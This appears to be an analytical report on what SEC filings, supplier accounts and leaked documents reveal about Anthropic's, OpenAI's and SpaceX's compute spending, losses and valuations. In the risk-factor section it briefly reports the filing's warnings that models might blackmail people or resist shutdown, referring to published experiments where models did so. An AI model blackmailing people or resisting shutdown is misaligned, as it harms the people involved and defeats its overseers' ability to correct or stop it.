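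A single total for compute does not show how much Anthropic spent on training new models and how much on serving customers. Between the second and third quarters, the compute bill rose by 77% while revenue rose by 47%. Anthropic may have been training a very large model, or new capacity may have arrived before there were customers for it. Price cuts would also have raised compute spending relative to revenue. Each explanation has different implications for a competitor, who cannot tell from the two totals which is correct.

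Anthropic's net loss can be a misleading guide to its scale. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) collects press reports of an $80.7 billion loss in the first half of the year, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had financed itself partly with convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, so the value of what it owed the lenders rose with the value of the company. It lost only $693 million on its operations, and in the second quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million.

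At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion in unused credit. That would have paid for more than three years of compute at the third quarter's rate, even without any revenue. The supply of chips and data centers may therefore limit Anthropic more than money does over the next few years.

### Why the totals for compute commitments disagree

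Regulation S-K used to require a table that added up a company's contractual obligations, but the SEC dropped the requirement in 2020. Companies must still describe the cash they will need, but may do so in several parts of the document. A reader who adds up these figures can easily combine amounts that aren't comparable or count the same contract twice.

| Total | Document | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
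| $518 billion | Confidential draft, September | Six suppliers, including contracts that Anthropic can cancel |
| $542–567 billion | S-1 of October 26, according to Forlini | $417 billion of contracts plus $125–150 billion of later capacity |
| About $800 billion | S-1 of October 26, according to Mowshowitz and Parekh | Probably a wider set of purchases and leases |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of November 2 | Purchase and lease obligations, without Google's later capacity |
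| $900.9 billion | Amendment of November 10 | Purchase and lease obligations, with payments until 2045 |

The lowest total predates the public filing. Reuters had seen a confidential draft, and its story, which appeared in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, gave Anthropic's expected spending with each of six suppliers (in billions of dollars):

111.1 (Google) + 110 (Amazon) + 31.4 (Microsoft) + 161.2 (Broadcom) + 84.5 (xAI) + 20 (AMD) = 518.2

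About 80% of this was payments that Anthropic either could not cancel or would owe even if it did not use the capacity. That matches the first four amounts, which total $413.7 billion. The $84.5 billion for xAI, now part of SpaceX, was an upper limit, and Anthropic could cancel most of it with 90 days' notice.

Some of the later increase came from larger contracts. By early November the minimum had risen to $121.3 billion for Google and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, and the upper limit for SpaceX had reached $120.5 billion. These changes add about $60 billion, far less than the difference between $518 billion and $895.4 billion, so most of the gap must come from contracts with other suppliers or from a different way of counting.

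Forlini's total consists of $125–150 billion for additional Google chips between 2028 and 2031, and $417 billion for what she described as a deal that Anthropic signed with various providers on December 31, 2025. That date cannot be right if the $417 billion includes the main contracts, because Anthropic signed with Google in March 2026, with Amazon in April and with SpaceX from May onward. December 31 is the date of Anthropic's last annual accounts, so the $417 billion is probably the total of the contracts it made after that date. Accountants list such contracts in a note on later events.

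Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion, as did Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Adding two more figures from Forlini's article, $120.5 billion for SpaceX and $125.2 billion of rent for data centers, gives a similar total of $788–813 billion. But this sum may count SpaceX twice, since its contracts also date from after December 2025 and could be part of the $417 billion. The agreement between Mowshowitz and Parekh doesn't confirm the total, because they may have added up the same figures.

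The amended totals are the best to use, but they leave out the additional Google chips, which would push the latest total above $1 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) notes that most, but not all, of the $900.9 billion is for compute and supporting infrastructure.

The dates of the payments matter more to a competitor than their total. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, while its compute spending in the third quarter ran at a rate of $39 billion a year. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. Some of the growth may come from higher prices, and suppliers may deliver late, but the public can now see that Anthropic planned to nearly double its spending within a year and then keep increasing it.

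Investors can also infer something about the company's private forecasts from these commitments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in December 2025 that Anthropic must order compute years before it knows how much revenue it will have. He said that the company therefore plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which he expects it to beat nine times out of ten. If it still plans this way, its managers believe they could pay these bills even after a few disappointing years. Investors have reason to care whether the managers are right because, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out, the company is bound by its contracts even though its customers can leave at any time.

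### Leased data centers and AI that improves AI

The filing also discloses a plan, called Anthropic Direct, to rely less on the big cloud companies. Partners will find the land, buildings and power and run the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computers inside. Anthropic began signing these agreements around the end of September and expects to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years, excluding interest. Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion of financing.

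Anthropic told investors why it wants to lease its own data centers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing capacity, own part of it and compete with it, so they might keep scarce chips for themselves or use what they learn about its needs. Leasing its own data centers could give Anthropic more privacy from its competitors, but it had to describe the plan publicly to raise the money.

Mowshowitz identifies Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. He reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A foreign government would have learned from the filing which research program Anthropic thinks will decide the competition, though Anthropic had already discussed AI-assisted research publicly.

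### What the filing reveals about unreleased models

In its November 2 amendment, Anthropic added a passage to the risk factors saying that its next generation of models might soon lead to a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Such an acceleration is one of the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic will apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic based this assessment on internal measurements and its expectations for future models. It said that none of its current models had crossed the threshold, but that it was still evaluating the data.

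Anthropic also admitted that it had once been slow to notice a large speedup in its research, and warned that this could happen again. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) published a Chinese translation of the passage on November 3. Its summary misleadingly described the event as an unnoticed jump in some models' abilities, but the passage is about the speed of research.

A company has a good legal reason to admit something like this. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states, including California, let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as a mere possibility when it had already happened. After that ruling, a company based in San Francisco would be unwise to warn that it might overlook a change in its research if it had already overlooked one. A company that chooses to discuss a risk can become obliged to disclose facts about it that it could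 otherwise have kept to itself.

IT之家 points out that sceptics can read the passage as advertising, since an imminent breakthrough makes the shares more attractive. Anthropic is liable for the prospectus, which is a reason to take the passage seriously, but the words "may soon" would be hard to prove false. The passage doesn't identify a model or include test results. However, it reveals that Anthropic's own measurements made the threshold look close, which no outsider could have worked out from the company's released products.

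Most of the filing's material on capability is less revealing. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quoted a warning that the company's products could pose an "existential risk to humanity". Other passages warn that models might blackmail people or resist shutdown. Anthropic had already published experiments in which its models did such things, so competitors learned little from these warnings. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger and treats making AI do what people want as a mostly routine problem. Lawyers tend to fill risk factors with everything that could go wrong, so it is hard to tell from 90 pages of them which risks the managers worry about.

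### How little investors learn about method

Anthropic told investors that it had spent years building software that assigns work to different kinds of chips across its cloud suppliers. The software keeps costs down and makes it easier to switch suppliers. Competitors learned that the software exists and roughly what it is for, but not how to build it.

Anthropic added some detail in its roadshow video for investors, in which co-founder Tom Brown described how the company trains and serves its Claude models on four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Some of this was new, according to Willison (2026), who made his own transcript because he could not find an official one. A list of chips helps outsiders estimate costs and computing power, but is of little help to anyone who wants to copy Claude. To make those estimates, outsiders would also need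 to know how much of the work each family does.

### SpaceX's prospectus compared

In the passage that Willison posted, SpaceX named both the model it was training and the data center, while Anthropic named neither in its warning about its next generation of models. SpaceX probably wanted investors to see that its spending on Colossus II would lead to a new product, in which case it had less to lose by giving these details.

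The costs in the two prospectuses are hard to compare because SpaceX owns its data centers and Anthropic rents. Much of SpaceX's spending on AI appears as capital expenditure, $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's compute expense that quarter was about $3.4 billion. SpaceX seems to have spent more than twice as much, but it bought equipment that will last for years, while Anthropic mostly paid for three months' use.

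## What suppliers, customers and shareholders disclose about a lab

Anthropic had published no accounts when SpaceX disclosed the price of their contract, and OpenAI still publishes none. But both do business with listed companies, which must disclose certain information to their own shareholders. A listed company must report a major contract on Form 8-K, unless it made the contract in the ordinary course of business. Its accounts must show when one customer brings in 10% or more of its revenue. If it holds a large enough stake to influence another company, usually 20% or more, it must include its share of that company's profit or loss in its own results. A lab can ask its partners to keep a contract confidential, but confidentiality agreements normally allow any disclosure the law requires.

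Accounting rules require a company to disclose a major customer's share of its revenue, but not the customer's name. Regulation S-K required the name in some cases until 2020, when the SEC loosened the rule, though Smalera wrote in June that the regulation still requires it. Many companies now write "Customer A" or "Customer B" instead of a name.

### What Anthropic pays SpaceX for a chip

When Anthropic announced the SpaceX deal, it gave the site (Colossus 1, in Memphis), the power (more than 300 megawatts) and the number of Nvidia GPUs (over 220,000). By the final version of SpaceX's prospectus, dated June 12, the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs in both Colossus data centers, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings. Together with the monthly payment, this was enough to work out what Anthropic was paying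 per chip:

price per GPU-hour = monthly payment ÷ (GPUs × hours in a month) = $1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730) ≈ $5.27

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the other 105,000 GPUs are Blackwells, they add about 260,000, which would mean Anthropic was paying around $3 an hour for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's assumptions about CoreWeave's prices imply $1.20–2 an hour. Short rentals usually cost more than long ones, but a competitor could reasonably conclude that Anthropic needed chips urgently.

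It was less clear how long the payments would last, since either side could leave on 90 days' notice. On May 28 Elon Musk described the deal on X as a 180-day lease. The two figures are consistent because, under the terms in the final prospectus, neither side could give notice during the first three months. SpaceX could therefore count on about six months of payments, some at a reduced rate, out of a possible three years. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Other labs could take this as a hint about SpaceX's plans for its own models.

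The public has never seen the contract. On May 29 the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered attaching it to the registration statement. SpaceX replied that the contract was ordinary business and that the company did not substantially depend on it, since other customers would quickly take the capacity and either side could end the contract. Both points are reasonable during a shortage of chips. But Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, pointed out that the contract was worth $15 billion a year to a company whose total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion. Investors could not read this exchange before they bought, because the SEC released the letters on July 13, a month after the shares began trading, according to Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026), in *Post-mortem*.

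### Identifying Customer B

SpaceX named Anthropic when it was selling shares, but none of its filings since then has done so. Its report for the second quarter attributed 19.5% of revenue to "Customer B". In the third-quarter report, filed on October 22, Customer B's share was 34.5% of $14.575 billion:

0.345 × $14.575 billion ≈ $5.03 billion

SpaceX described Customer B as a buyer of computing power. Google had also agreed to rent some, but its payments would not start until October, which left Anthropic as the only known candidate. The contract in the prospectus would have brought in only $3.75 billion for the quarter, so readers could also tell that Anthropic was now renting more computing power or paying more for the same amount.

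Anthropic's registration statement, published four days later, confirmed that the companies had amended their agreements. The monthly payment would reach about $3.1 billion in December, nearly 2.5 times the original rate, and neither side could give notice before January 2027. On October 29, Bloomberg reported that Customer B was Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Anthropic declined to comment.

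Anthropic's compute spending also supports identifying it as Customer B. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the company's amended filing of November 2 put its spending on short-term compute at $5.0 billion for the quarter. Customer B paid SpaceX almost exactly that amount. The match is not conclusive, because Anthropic also has contracts with smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda (杨, *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元*).

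SpaceX's figures also improve the estimate of Anthropic's computing power. The range of 2.2–3.7 million H100-equivalents for the third quarter was calculated as if Anthropic paid CoreWeave's prices for everything. But about half of its $9.86 billion bill apparently went to SpaceX, which charged more. At $3 an hour, Anthropic could rent about 750,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceX for $5.03 billion. At CoreWeave's prices, it could rent another 1.1–1.8 million with the remaining $4.8 billion, for a total of 1.8–2.6 million. If the amended contract did not change the price per chip much, Anthropic had roughly 1.5 to 2.2 times as much compute as in December 2025, and had probably not tripled it.

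SpaceX did not announce the amendment on Form 8-K. Cape Fear Advisors counted ten 8-Ks since the prospectus, and the only one that covered a major new contract was for an unrelated merger. A supplier that treats its contracts with a lab as ordinary business can more than double their size without disclosing the increase until its next quarterly report, and even then it can leave out the lab's name.

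### Oracle's contract and Broadcom's forecast

Oracle disclosed a contract two years before it was due to produce revenue. On June 30, 2025 it filed an 8-K with remarks that its chief executive, Safra Catz, was about to make to employees, presumably so that staff would not know more than shareholders. According to the remarks, Oracle had signed several large cloud agreements, including one that should bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027. For comparison, Oracle's total revenue in fiscal 2025 was $57.4 billion, and the cloud infrastructure market was worth $268 billion in 2024, according to IT Channel Oxygen.

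Oracle did not disclose the customer, the site or the number of chips. On the day of the filing, SiliconANGLE (2025) named OpenAI as the most likely customer, because the two companies were already partners in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. Very few companies could have signed a contract that large, so withholding the name protected the customer less than it would have in a market with many large buyers. Even without the name, competitors learned that some company planned to use far more compute in 2027 than any lab was using in 2025.

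Suppliers also discuss their customers in calls with analysts. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, described OpenAI and Anthropic as becoming hyperscalers. Some analysts thought his sales forecast was low. Tan answered that Broadcom could ship many more chips but that he wasn't sure customers could put them to use on time, partly because data center sites were scarce. He was defending his forecast, but his answer also gave competitors a reason to think that a shortage of sites, more than of chips, might limit the labs next.

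### Calculating OpenAI's loss from Microsoft's accounts

Microsoft, which also has contractual rights to OpenAI's technology, had put $11.6 billion into the lab by the end of September 2025. It accounts for this stake by the equity method, adding its share of OpenAI's profit or loss to its own. For the three months to September, Microsoft (2025) reported that its investment in OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.086 billion, almost six times as much as a year earlier.

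Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so journalists could estimate the lab's total loss:

OpenAI's loss ≈ reduction in Microsoft's profit ÷ Microsoft's share of OpenAI = $3.086 billion ÷ 0.27 ≈ $11.4 billion

Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* gives a slightly higher figure, which fits Microsoft's rounded $3.1 billion. heise online's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI* puts the loss at up to $12.1 billion.

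Both inputs are uncertain. The $3.086 billion is Microsoft's charge after tax savings. The charge before tax was $4.1 billion, according to VectorShift, and this is probably the better figure because Microsoft's taxes don't affect OpenAI's loss. The 27% comes from an agreement the companies signed in October, after the quarter had ended. Game Industry Library (2026), which summarizes Microsoft's next quarterly report, says this is an "as-converted" share, which treats investments that can turn into shares as if they already had. Microsoft's share of the losses between July and September may therefore have been different. The table shows how much the result would change if it had been one third.

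| Reduction in Microsoft's profit | OpenAI's loss if Microsoft's share was 27% | OpenAI's loss if Microsoft's share was one third |
|---|---|---|
| $3.086 billion (after tax) | $11.4 billion | $9.3 billion |
| $4.1 billion (before tax) | $15.2 billion | $12.3 billion |

Before tax, OpenAI's loss was larger than the $11.5 billion in the headlines. Outsiders still could not tell how much of it OpenAI had spent, because part of it may have been an accounting adjustment like the one that caused most of Anthropic's loss in the first half of 2026.

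The method failed in the next quarter. Microsoft reported that its investment in OpenAI had added $7.583 billion to its net income. Dividing that by Microsoft's 27% stake would give OpenAI an absurd profit of $28 billion in three months. The gain presumably came from the October agreement, which changed Microsoft's stake, rather than from OpenAI's business. The calculation is useful only in quarters when nothing unusual happens to the shareholder's stake.

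Amazon's and Google's results reveal less about Anthropic's operations, because these companies revalue their stakes when the lab's valuation rises. Smalera cites a Fortune report that such revaluations accounted for roughly half of both companies' recent AI profit gains. Outsiders can learn from these revaluations what investors think Anthropic is worth, but not what it earns or spends.

### What lenders need to know

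In June 2026, Apollo and Blackstone were arranging a $36 billion financing of chips for Anthropic. It consisted of two sets of senior notes, of about $6 billion and $25 billion, whose buyers would be repaid first, and $4.5 billion of riskier notes. The data centers for the chips were reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. The public learned these details from the press, because sellers of private debt give their documents only to potential buyers. A borrower can choose those buyers, but it needs many of them to sell this much debt, and any of them may talk to a reporter.

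Guarantees and loans by listed companies also leave a public record. On October 27 Broadcom filed an 8-K under the heading for new financial obligations. AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026) reports that Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley had announced a $63 billion transaction with Broadcom to pay for Anthropic's computing capacity, with deliveries from 2027. Competitors therefore knew the supplier, the purpose and the approximate date at least two months before the first delivery.

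### Combining the disclosures

No single document described the SpaceX contract fully. Readers had to combine several, which came from both companies and the press.

| Date in 2026 | Source | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| May 6 | Anthropic's announcement | Supplier, site, power and number of chips at Colossus 1 |
| May 20 | SpaceX's first public prospectus | Monthly price, end date, 90-day exit and use of Colossus II |
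| June | SpaceX's amended and final prospectuses | About 325,000 GPUs in all, and no notice in the first three months |
| October 22 | SpaceX's quarterly report | About $5.03 billion from an unnamed customer in the third quarter |
| October 26 | Anthropic's registration statement | About $3.1 billion a month from December, and no notice before January 2027 |
| October 29 | Bloomberg | Customer B's identity |

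Competitors get very different amounts of warning. SpaceX published the price of Anthropic's contract when the chips were already coming into use, but it disclosed its deal with Google on June 5, almost four months before payments were due to begin. Google would pay $920 million a month from October, provided that SpaceX delivered 110,000 GPUs by September 30, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. If those were all the chips Google was getting, it would pay about $11.50 an hour for each, more than twice Anthropic's original price. The difference may be because Google's chips are much newer, or because more chips will follow.

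Even quarterly reports can be too slow to catch new capacity before a lab uses it. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had brought the first part of Colossus II online in 91 days, compared with about two years for a typical new 100-megawatt data center. A supplier that builds this fast can start and finish a cluster (a group of linked chips) between quarterly reports.

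### Backlogs, conditions and double counting

Companies often report future business only as a total. At the end of September 2025, Microsoft had $392 billion of commercial contracts still to fulfil, 51% more than a year earlier. VectorShift attributes a jump in new orders that quarter to OpenAI, but Microsoft's press release did not break down the total by customer. The total is a poor measure of OpenAI's plans because it includes other customers' contracts and excludes the further $250 billion that OpenAI promised in October to spend on Microsoft's cloud.

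A signed contract may also never lead to any compute. Google could leave its deal with SpaceX, or take fewer chips, if SpaceX delivered late. Anthropic's own filing listed $213.8 billion of commitments that either depended on conditions such as a partner's financing, facilities or approvals, or came with a right to cancel. Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of this to fall due by the end of September 2027. A competitor that planned around the full amount might spend billions to match data centers that are never built.

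The same chips can appear in several companies' figures. When Anthropic rents a GPU at Colossus, Nvidia has already counted it as revenue and SpaceX as capital expenditure, and Anthropic then counts the rent as a commitment. Adding these amounts would make the AI industry look much larger than it is. Financing can also be counted twice. The $42 billion that Anthropic may borrow from Broadcom may overlap with the banks' $63 billion, so the total could be anywhere from $63 billion to $105 billion. To avoid counting compute twice, an analyst has to trace the chips to the data center where they run and count them there.

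## Fundraising pitches, valuations and leaked accounts

Suppliers and shareholders disclose what a lab has bought or how much money it has lost. Investors in a private funding round also see what the lab plans to do next, which is more useful to a competitor. No law requires labs to publish these plans, and investors usually promise to keep them confidential, but journalists have obtained many.

### From the pitch deck to the press

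A company raising private money usually begins with a pitch deck, a short set of slides about what it is building, how large the market might be and how much money it needs. Funds that stay interested sign a confidentiality agreement and get access to a data room, an online folder of accounts, forecasts and major contracts. Many venture funds won't sign anything just to see a deck, because they look at hundreds of companies a year and some of these compete with each other. The deck may therefore contain the company's boldest plans despite being the least protected document. A few well-known founders can skip most of this process and raise billions on their reputations.

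When it raised $30 billion in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) named 39 investors. Others presumably saw the documents and declined. If each of the 39 had only a 2% chance of leaking, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.98³⁹ ≈ 55%

The real risk of a leak may well be higher, because each firm shows the documents to several partners, analysts and lawyers. A lab whose forecasts appear in a newspaper can sue whoever broke the confidentiality agreement only after identifying them.

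Investment firms also pitch to their own prospective investors. In January 2026, a month before it co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round, Coatue showed such investors slides about the company. *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030* (Newcomer, 2026) describes the slides, which came from an anonymous source. Coatue expected Anthropic to have revenue of $18 billion in 2026. This matches the top of Anthropic's own forecast, which Muppidi obtained separately for *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%*, so Coatue probably based its slides on information from Anthropic.

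Repeated leaks let outsiders follow how a plan changes. In September 2025, *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* (Wong, 2025) reported a projection that OpenAI had given investors. That figure must mean cash spent beyond revenue, since OpenAI's costs in 2025 alone were $34 billion. *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* (Muppidi and Palazzolo) reported a later forecast that more than doubled the expected cash burn. If adding $111 billion more than doubled it, the new total was below $222 billion. By September 2026, the Financial Times had seen a presentation showing a deficit of $278 billion for 2026–2030, according to *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026). The periods and definitions differ a little, but a competitor could see that OpenAI planned to spend far more than its revenue, and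 that the planned gap was growing. It could also see the timing, because The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives $25 billion of burn for 2026 and $57 billion for 2027.

### Anthropic's 2023 pitch

An early Anthropic pitch deck revealed more about technology than any of these forecasts. TechCrunch published parts of it in April 2023, when investors valued the company at about $4 billion. Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the time. Training it would take on the order of 10²⁵ calculations on clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs, and Anthropic expected to spend $1 billion over 18 months. It told investors that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" and that whoever trained the best models of 2025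 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up.

The deck revealed Anthropic's scale, its direction and the capability it hoped for, but little about its methods. The fundraising went roughly to plan. By that autumn Anthropic's total funding was between $2.7 billion and $5.45 billion, depending on how much of Amazon's promised money one counts. The technical plan is hard to check because Anthropic never released a model called Claude-Next, but the planned training compute was realistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.

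The budget soon looked small, as Anthropic spent $1 billion on compute about every nine days in the third quarter of 2026. The prediction of an unbeatable lead looks doubtful, partly because of Anthropic's own success. OpenAI had far higher sales than Anthropic in 2023, but by May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was about twice what OpenAI had reported in March.

### OpenAI's accounts for 2024 and 2025

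A company's audited annual accounts are more reliable than its forecasts because auditors have checked them. In June 2026 Ed Zitron, a blogger and critic of the AI industry, published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had already submitted a confidential draft registration to the SEC but had not filed publicly. The table gives the main figures from Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

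| OpenAI, billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 5.09 | 38.53 |

Most headlines used the last line of OpenAI's accounts, which is the least informative. OpenAI's full net loss in 2025 was $60.35 billion, of which $41.55 billion was an accounting adjustment like Anthropic's, from revaluing investors' rights to OpenAI shares. The accounts then assign $21.82 billion of the loss to other owners within the group, which leaves $38.53 billion. This step is normal for a group with outside owners, though Zitron describes it as removing costs. The operating loss is a better guide to the business. It grew 2.4-fold while revenue grew 3.5-fold,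 which is much less alarming than a loss that grew nearly eightfold. Press reports put the cash OpenAI used in 2025 at only about $8 billion.

Calculations from Microsoft's results put OpenAI's loss for July to September 2025 at roughly $9–15 billion. The accounts show that OpenAI's operating loss averaged $5.2 billion a quarter that year, so much of the calculated loss was probably an accounting adjustment.

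The most useful figure for a competitor may be OpenAI's $17.2 billion bill from Microsoft. It includes $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue, which is probably mostly the cost of running models for users. These two items total $16.6 billion, close to the $16 billion of cloud spending that the press had already reported, so competitors who trusted the earlier leak were about right. But OpenAI's total spending on compute may be higher because it also uses other suppliers.

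Some of OpenAI's revenue also came from its own shareholders. In 2025, SoftBank, one of its largest investors, paid it $867 million and Microsoft paid it $303 million, which together equals 9% of its revenue. Cape Fear Advisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, identified these dealings with shareholders as one of the things the headline numbers depend on. A lab whose investors are also its customers can look more popular than it is, though 9% is too little to make much difference.

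### How little compute goes into final training runs

The published figures show what OpenAI spends on research, but not how it divides the money between trying out ideas and training the models it releases. Epoch AI estimated the split for 2024, starting from documents that OpenAI shared with investors that September, as reported by The Information and The New York Times. The documents put the year's compute costs at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research.

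OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years", so the $1 billion was only part of what it had spent. Epoch AI assumed that the period was two years:

R&D compute = $3 billion + (2 × $1 billion) = $5 billion

With a three-year period, the total would be $6 billion.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, those that directly produced the models OpenAI released. It counted models released up to the end of March 2025, because a lab pays for training some months before a release. GPT-4.5 was the most expensive. Epoch AI judged the size of the cluster used to train it partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona.

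cost = number of GPUs × days × 24 × price per GPU-hour

Low: 40,000 × 90 × 24 × $1.50 ≈ $130 million

High: 100,000 × 165 × 24 × $3 ≈ $1.19 billion

Each input is the 10th or 90th percentile of its range, and all three are unlikely to be that low or that high at once, so the true cost is probably well inside these limits. Mid-range values give about $400 million. Adding GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo, the "o-series" reasoning models and some smaller ones brings the total to around $500 million, or about 10% of the $5 billion.

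The exact share of R&D compute used for final training runs is uncertain, but the conclusion that it was a minority is much firmer. Even at the high estimate, GPT-4.5 would account for less than a quarter of the R&D compute. The final runs would have to cost five times Epoch AI's estimate to reach half. The weakest input was the spending figure, which came from a fundraising document and included a forecast for the last quarter. The audited accounts have since made it more credible. OpenAI's research and development expense of $7.81 billion in 2024 could include about $5 billion of compute as well as salaries, and its $2.65 billion cost of revenue could include $1.8 billion of inference.

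OpenAI spent the other $4.5 billion or so on experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models it never released. Some of that money could have paid for a large secret model, but a reader could not tell from the spending figures whether it paid for that or for thousands of small experiments.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese labs that disclosed their R&D compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

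| Lab | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding that model, the share falls to about 12%. The shares also measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

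To price most of the training runs, Denain and Wu used this formula:

cost = calculations ÷ (chip's peak calculations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15–35% for the main stage of training, prices of $1.50–3 per chip-hour, and a peak of 989 trillion calculations per second. On those assumptions, the 10²⁵ calculations in Anthropic's 2023 pitch would cost between $12 million and $56 million. The run would have cost more on the older chips in use at the time, and the $1 billion budget presumably also covered salaries. Still, Anthropic seems to have planned to spend most of the money on something other than the final run.

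If most of the cost comes from finding out what works, followers who learn this from the leading labs should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, which it could use to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a firm conclusion.

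Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, less than the $10.59 billion OpenAI owed Microsoft alone. Zitron thought the Microsoft figure was most likely the cost of training models. If OpenAI divided its R&D compute spending as it had in 2024, only about $1 billion went into final training runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and outsiders do not know whether it still divides its spending the same way.

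### What a valuation reveals

A lab may want to hide its accounts, but it usually announces its valuation. Peterson worked backwards from that figure to the revenue that would justify it:

value = Σ (Rₜ × mₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ + (R₁₀ × m₁₀ × (1 + g)) ÷ ((r − g) × (1 + r)¹⁰)

Here *R* is revenue in year *t*, and *m* is the cash margin, the share of revenue left after all costs, taxes and investment. The sum covers the first ten years, and the last term covers all later years, when revenue grows at a steady rate *g*, which Peterson sets at 2%. The discount rate, *r*, is the yearly return investors demand, and it rises with interest rates and the risk of the business. For Anthropic's $965 billion valuation of May 2026, the result depends mostly on two assumptions.

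| Discount rate | Cash margin in year ten | Revenue needed in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1,469 billion |
| 15% | 40% | $879 billion |
| 10% | 25% | $638 billion |
| 10% | 40% | $386 billion |

The same price is therefore consistent with revenue expectations that differ by a factor of almost four. The price can also change a great deal without any news about AI. If investors expected the revenue in the first row but began to accept a return of 10% instead of 15%, Anthropic's value under the same formula would rise from $965 billion to about $2.2 trillion. A change that large within a few months would be extraordinary, but smaller ones are common. A valuation can also rise because a competitor has had a setback.

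Investors in private rounds often get preferred shares, which may entitle them to their money back before other shareholders receive anything. A headline valuation is the price of these safer shares multiplied by the total number of shares, so it can overstate what the company is worth. Investors that are also suppliers, such as Amazon and the memory-chip makers, can afford to pay more for Anthropic's shares than a purely financial investor would, because they profit when Anthropic buys more computers.

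Peterson also asks what the valuations imply about the labs' direction. Under the assumptions in the first row, OpenAI and Anthropic together would need $2.79 trillion of revenue in year ten, or 56% of a hypothetical $5 trillion in world spending on AI software and services in 2036. Investors might therefore be counting on other income, such as royalties on drugs that AI helps to discover. Peterson found public signs that both labs are interested in such scientific work, but could not establish that investors had counted on it. They might instead have assumed higher margins or paid too much.

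### Anthropic's rise from $380 billion to $965 billion

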